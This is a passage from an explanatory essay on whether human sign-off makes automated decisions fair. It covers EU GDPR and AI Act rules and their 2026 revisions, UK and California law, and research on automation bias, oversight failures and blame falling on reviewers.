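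National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, preferred the old structure. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps both the prohibition and the wording about a person's right. Its May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

Both the Commission and this draft would make the contract exception easier to rely on by letting an organisation automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could have made it. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec argue in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by Turki, that this would have strengthened Uber's position against its drivers.

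People might lose little from this change where the human reviewer was never really deciding. A lender that now has an employee rubber-stamp each refusal could admit that the refusals are automatic and have someone properly review the ones people contest. But then only people who complain would get a human decision, and they would need evidence to complain effectively.

Uber drivers used their right of access to personal data to find out how the company's systems treated them. The Commission's proposal could let employers refuse such requests if a worker wanted the data for a purpose other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. The Council's May draft is narrower and would require the organisation to show that the request was abusive.

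EU governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks on the final text can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions, so its duties still apply when a human signs off. The heaviest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits.

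Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. The article also requires that they be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. Article 26 requires an organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

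Article 14 requires more than a signature, but most of it concerns what an overseer can do, and people often don't use the powers they have. For example, most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Knowing about automation bias may help a little, but an overseer who knows she tends to accept the machine's outputs still has to find out which ones are wrong.

One rule in Article 14 differs from the others because it requires people to check the system's result. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or another physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Even so, two people who look at the same match may make the same mistake.

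Neither article limits caseload, though "support" could be read to include enough time. If the foundation gives the officer a three-hour afternoon for 100 files, she has less than two minutes for each. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. They consider it crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. A regulator could similarly ask how many verdicts an officer can review per hour.

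The Act also treats preparatory work more leniently than the SCHUFA judges did. As adopted in 2024, it exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they only prepare for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover tools that profile individuals, so a system that scores the nurses probably wouldn't qualify. A system that only sorts their documents might qualify, even if the officer never opens the ones it puts last.

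These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is separate from its data protection package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason stated in the official text is that technical standards were delayed.

It also exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and avoid Article 14 for as long as the design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

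The same law softened a duty that supports good oversight. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development. The EU said it made the change because the stricter duty burdened smaller firms in particular.

### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK and California

British law now uses a test that sounds closer to requiring deliberation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

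But the Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify. According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, a British foundation could generally let the assistant refuse bursaries by itself, as long as the foundation told applicants about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

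The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and its consultation closed on 29 May. According to Chambers, the ICO expects a human to be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and to have the authority to change it. The human's involvement must also be active and genuine. An officer who could overrule the assistant but never opens a file would have trouble meeting that standard.

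Many employers apparently don't meet it either. According to A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. These employers may not be typical, and "often" is vague, but the finding suggests that organisations don't reliably create meaningful involvement even when their legal position depends on it.

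California has the most specific definition. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. They apply when a business uses technology to replace human decision-making or substantially replace it, which means using the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

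- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. From then on, they must tell people before using it, explain its use on request, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a human. The rules cover businesses, so they would not normally apply to a non-profit foundation.

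An earlier draft had also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. Like the SCHUFA test, this provision would have applied however carefully a person reviewed the result. The regulator dropped it in 2025, and the final rules apply only if human involvement is missing or inadequate.

| Rule | What the person must be able to do | Must she look beyond the AI's output? | Status in December 2026 |
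|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Change the decision | Yes, under the 2018 guidelines | In force, under revision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, override and stop the system | Not stated | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| UK's 2025 Act | Change the decision before it takes effect | Not stated in the Act | In force, guidance in draft |
| California's rules | Interpret the output and change the decision | Yes | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

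None of the four sets a minimum time for each case or gives the reviewer a say over the criteria. California comes closest to protecting her view of the options, because it requires her to analyse information other than the AI's output. That protection depends largely on whether she reads the applicant's own letter or the AI's summary of it.

The GDPR, the UK's Act and California's rules also give organisations an incentive to describe their reviewers as thoughtful, because an organisation that can show enough human involvement avoids some or all of the duties attached to automated decisions. Applicants lose protections when that happens, and they can't see how the reviewers work.

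### Can people do the overseeing?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research mostly finds people can't do reliably. The policies may then do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm.

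The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this kind of oversight in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

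This experiment is strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to catch discrimination. They might fail because discrimination is often a pattern across many cases. An officer who sees the assistant refuse one male nurse can't tell whether it marks men down, but someone with a table of all 100 verdicts might notice at once. The experiment provides less evidence about errors visible in a single file, such as a wrong date of birth.

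People did catch errors of that second kind in an older study of a real system. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the system display the wrong score, and staff were less likely to follow the score's recommendation in those cases.

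The hotline staff could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records. The clinicians who heavily edited AI notes of their own consultations could similarly draw on what they knew. Green's conclusion therefore seems too pessimistic for people who have their own information about the case. It is more convincing for someone who sees only the system's verdict and can only accept or reject it. A law that guarantees reviewers authority but not information may therefore omit the more useful of the two.

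Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. The foundation could do a modest version of this by planting some wrong verdicts among the 100 and counting how many the officer catches. If she catches few of them, the foundation can't honestly list her review as a safeguard, but it could give her more time or use one of the designs that make people judge first, then test her again.

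### Who takes the blame?

Weak oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares a person who has little control over an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the person takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

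One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. An indicator light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had acted on what their instruments showed.

Suppose a newspaper finds that the foundation refused nearly every applicant who had taken a career break. The foundation could reply that an experienced officer reviewed each case and was free to overrule the assistant. It would be telling the truth but leaving out that she had less than two minutes per file and no table of the verdicts.

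The laws described here don't generally put the blame on the person who signs off. The GDPR's duties fall on the organisation that controls the data, and the AI Act's on the companies that supply and use the system. She is more exposed to discipline by her employer and to public criticism. Professionals whose signature carries personal responsibility face a greater risk. For example, a police officer in Utah who certifies an AI-drafted report personally vouches for its accuracy, no matter how much time the department allowed for checking it.

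Overseers can still deserve some blame, for example when a reviewer has an hour for a file and spends it on her phone. But Elish's point is about people whose responsibility exceeds their control, so a fair inquiry would begin with the reviewer's caseload, what was on her screen, and what happened to colleagues who overruled the system.

### Records and appeals

A defender of these laws could accept most of this and still want to keep them. Even a poor reviewer gives the organisation a reason to record who approved what, and gives the applicant someone to appeal to. The law helped the Uber drivers even though Uber's reviewers had not saved their accounts. It required meaningful intervention, so Uber had to prove in court that this had taken place, and for three drivers it couldn't.

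For many kinds of high-risk AI, Article 86 of the AI Act will similarly let people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on the system ask what role it played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even if a human made the final choice, so an organisation can't avoid it by having someone sign off.

This reply supports records and appeals more than it supports routine sign-off. In the case of the cancelled humanities grants, the judge could hold the government responsible because emails and spreadsheets showed how the officials had worked. An organisation can keep such records and answer for its decisions without pretending that somebody thought about each one.

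Appeals can also improve the decision, because the applicant may supply facts that neither the assistant nor the officer had. A nurse might explain that she took a career break to care for her father. But many people never appeal, and an appeal reviewer who sees only the original file and the assistant's verdict is no better placed to decide than the officer was.
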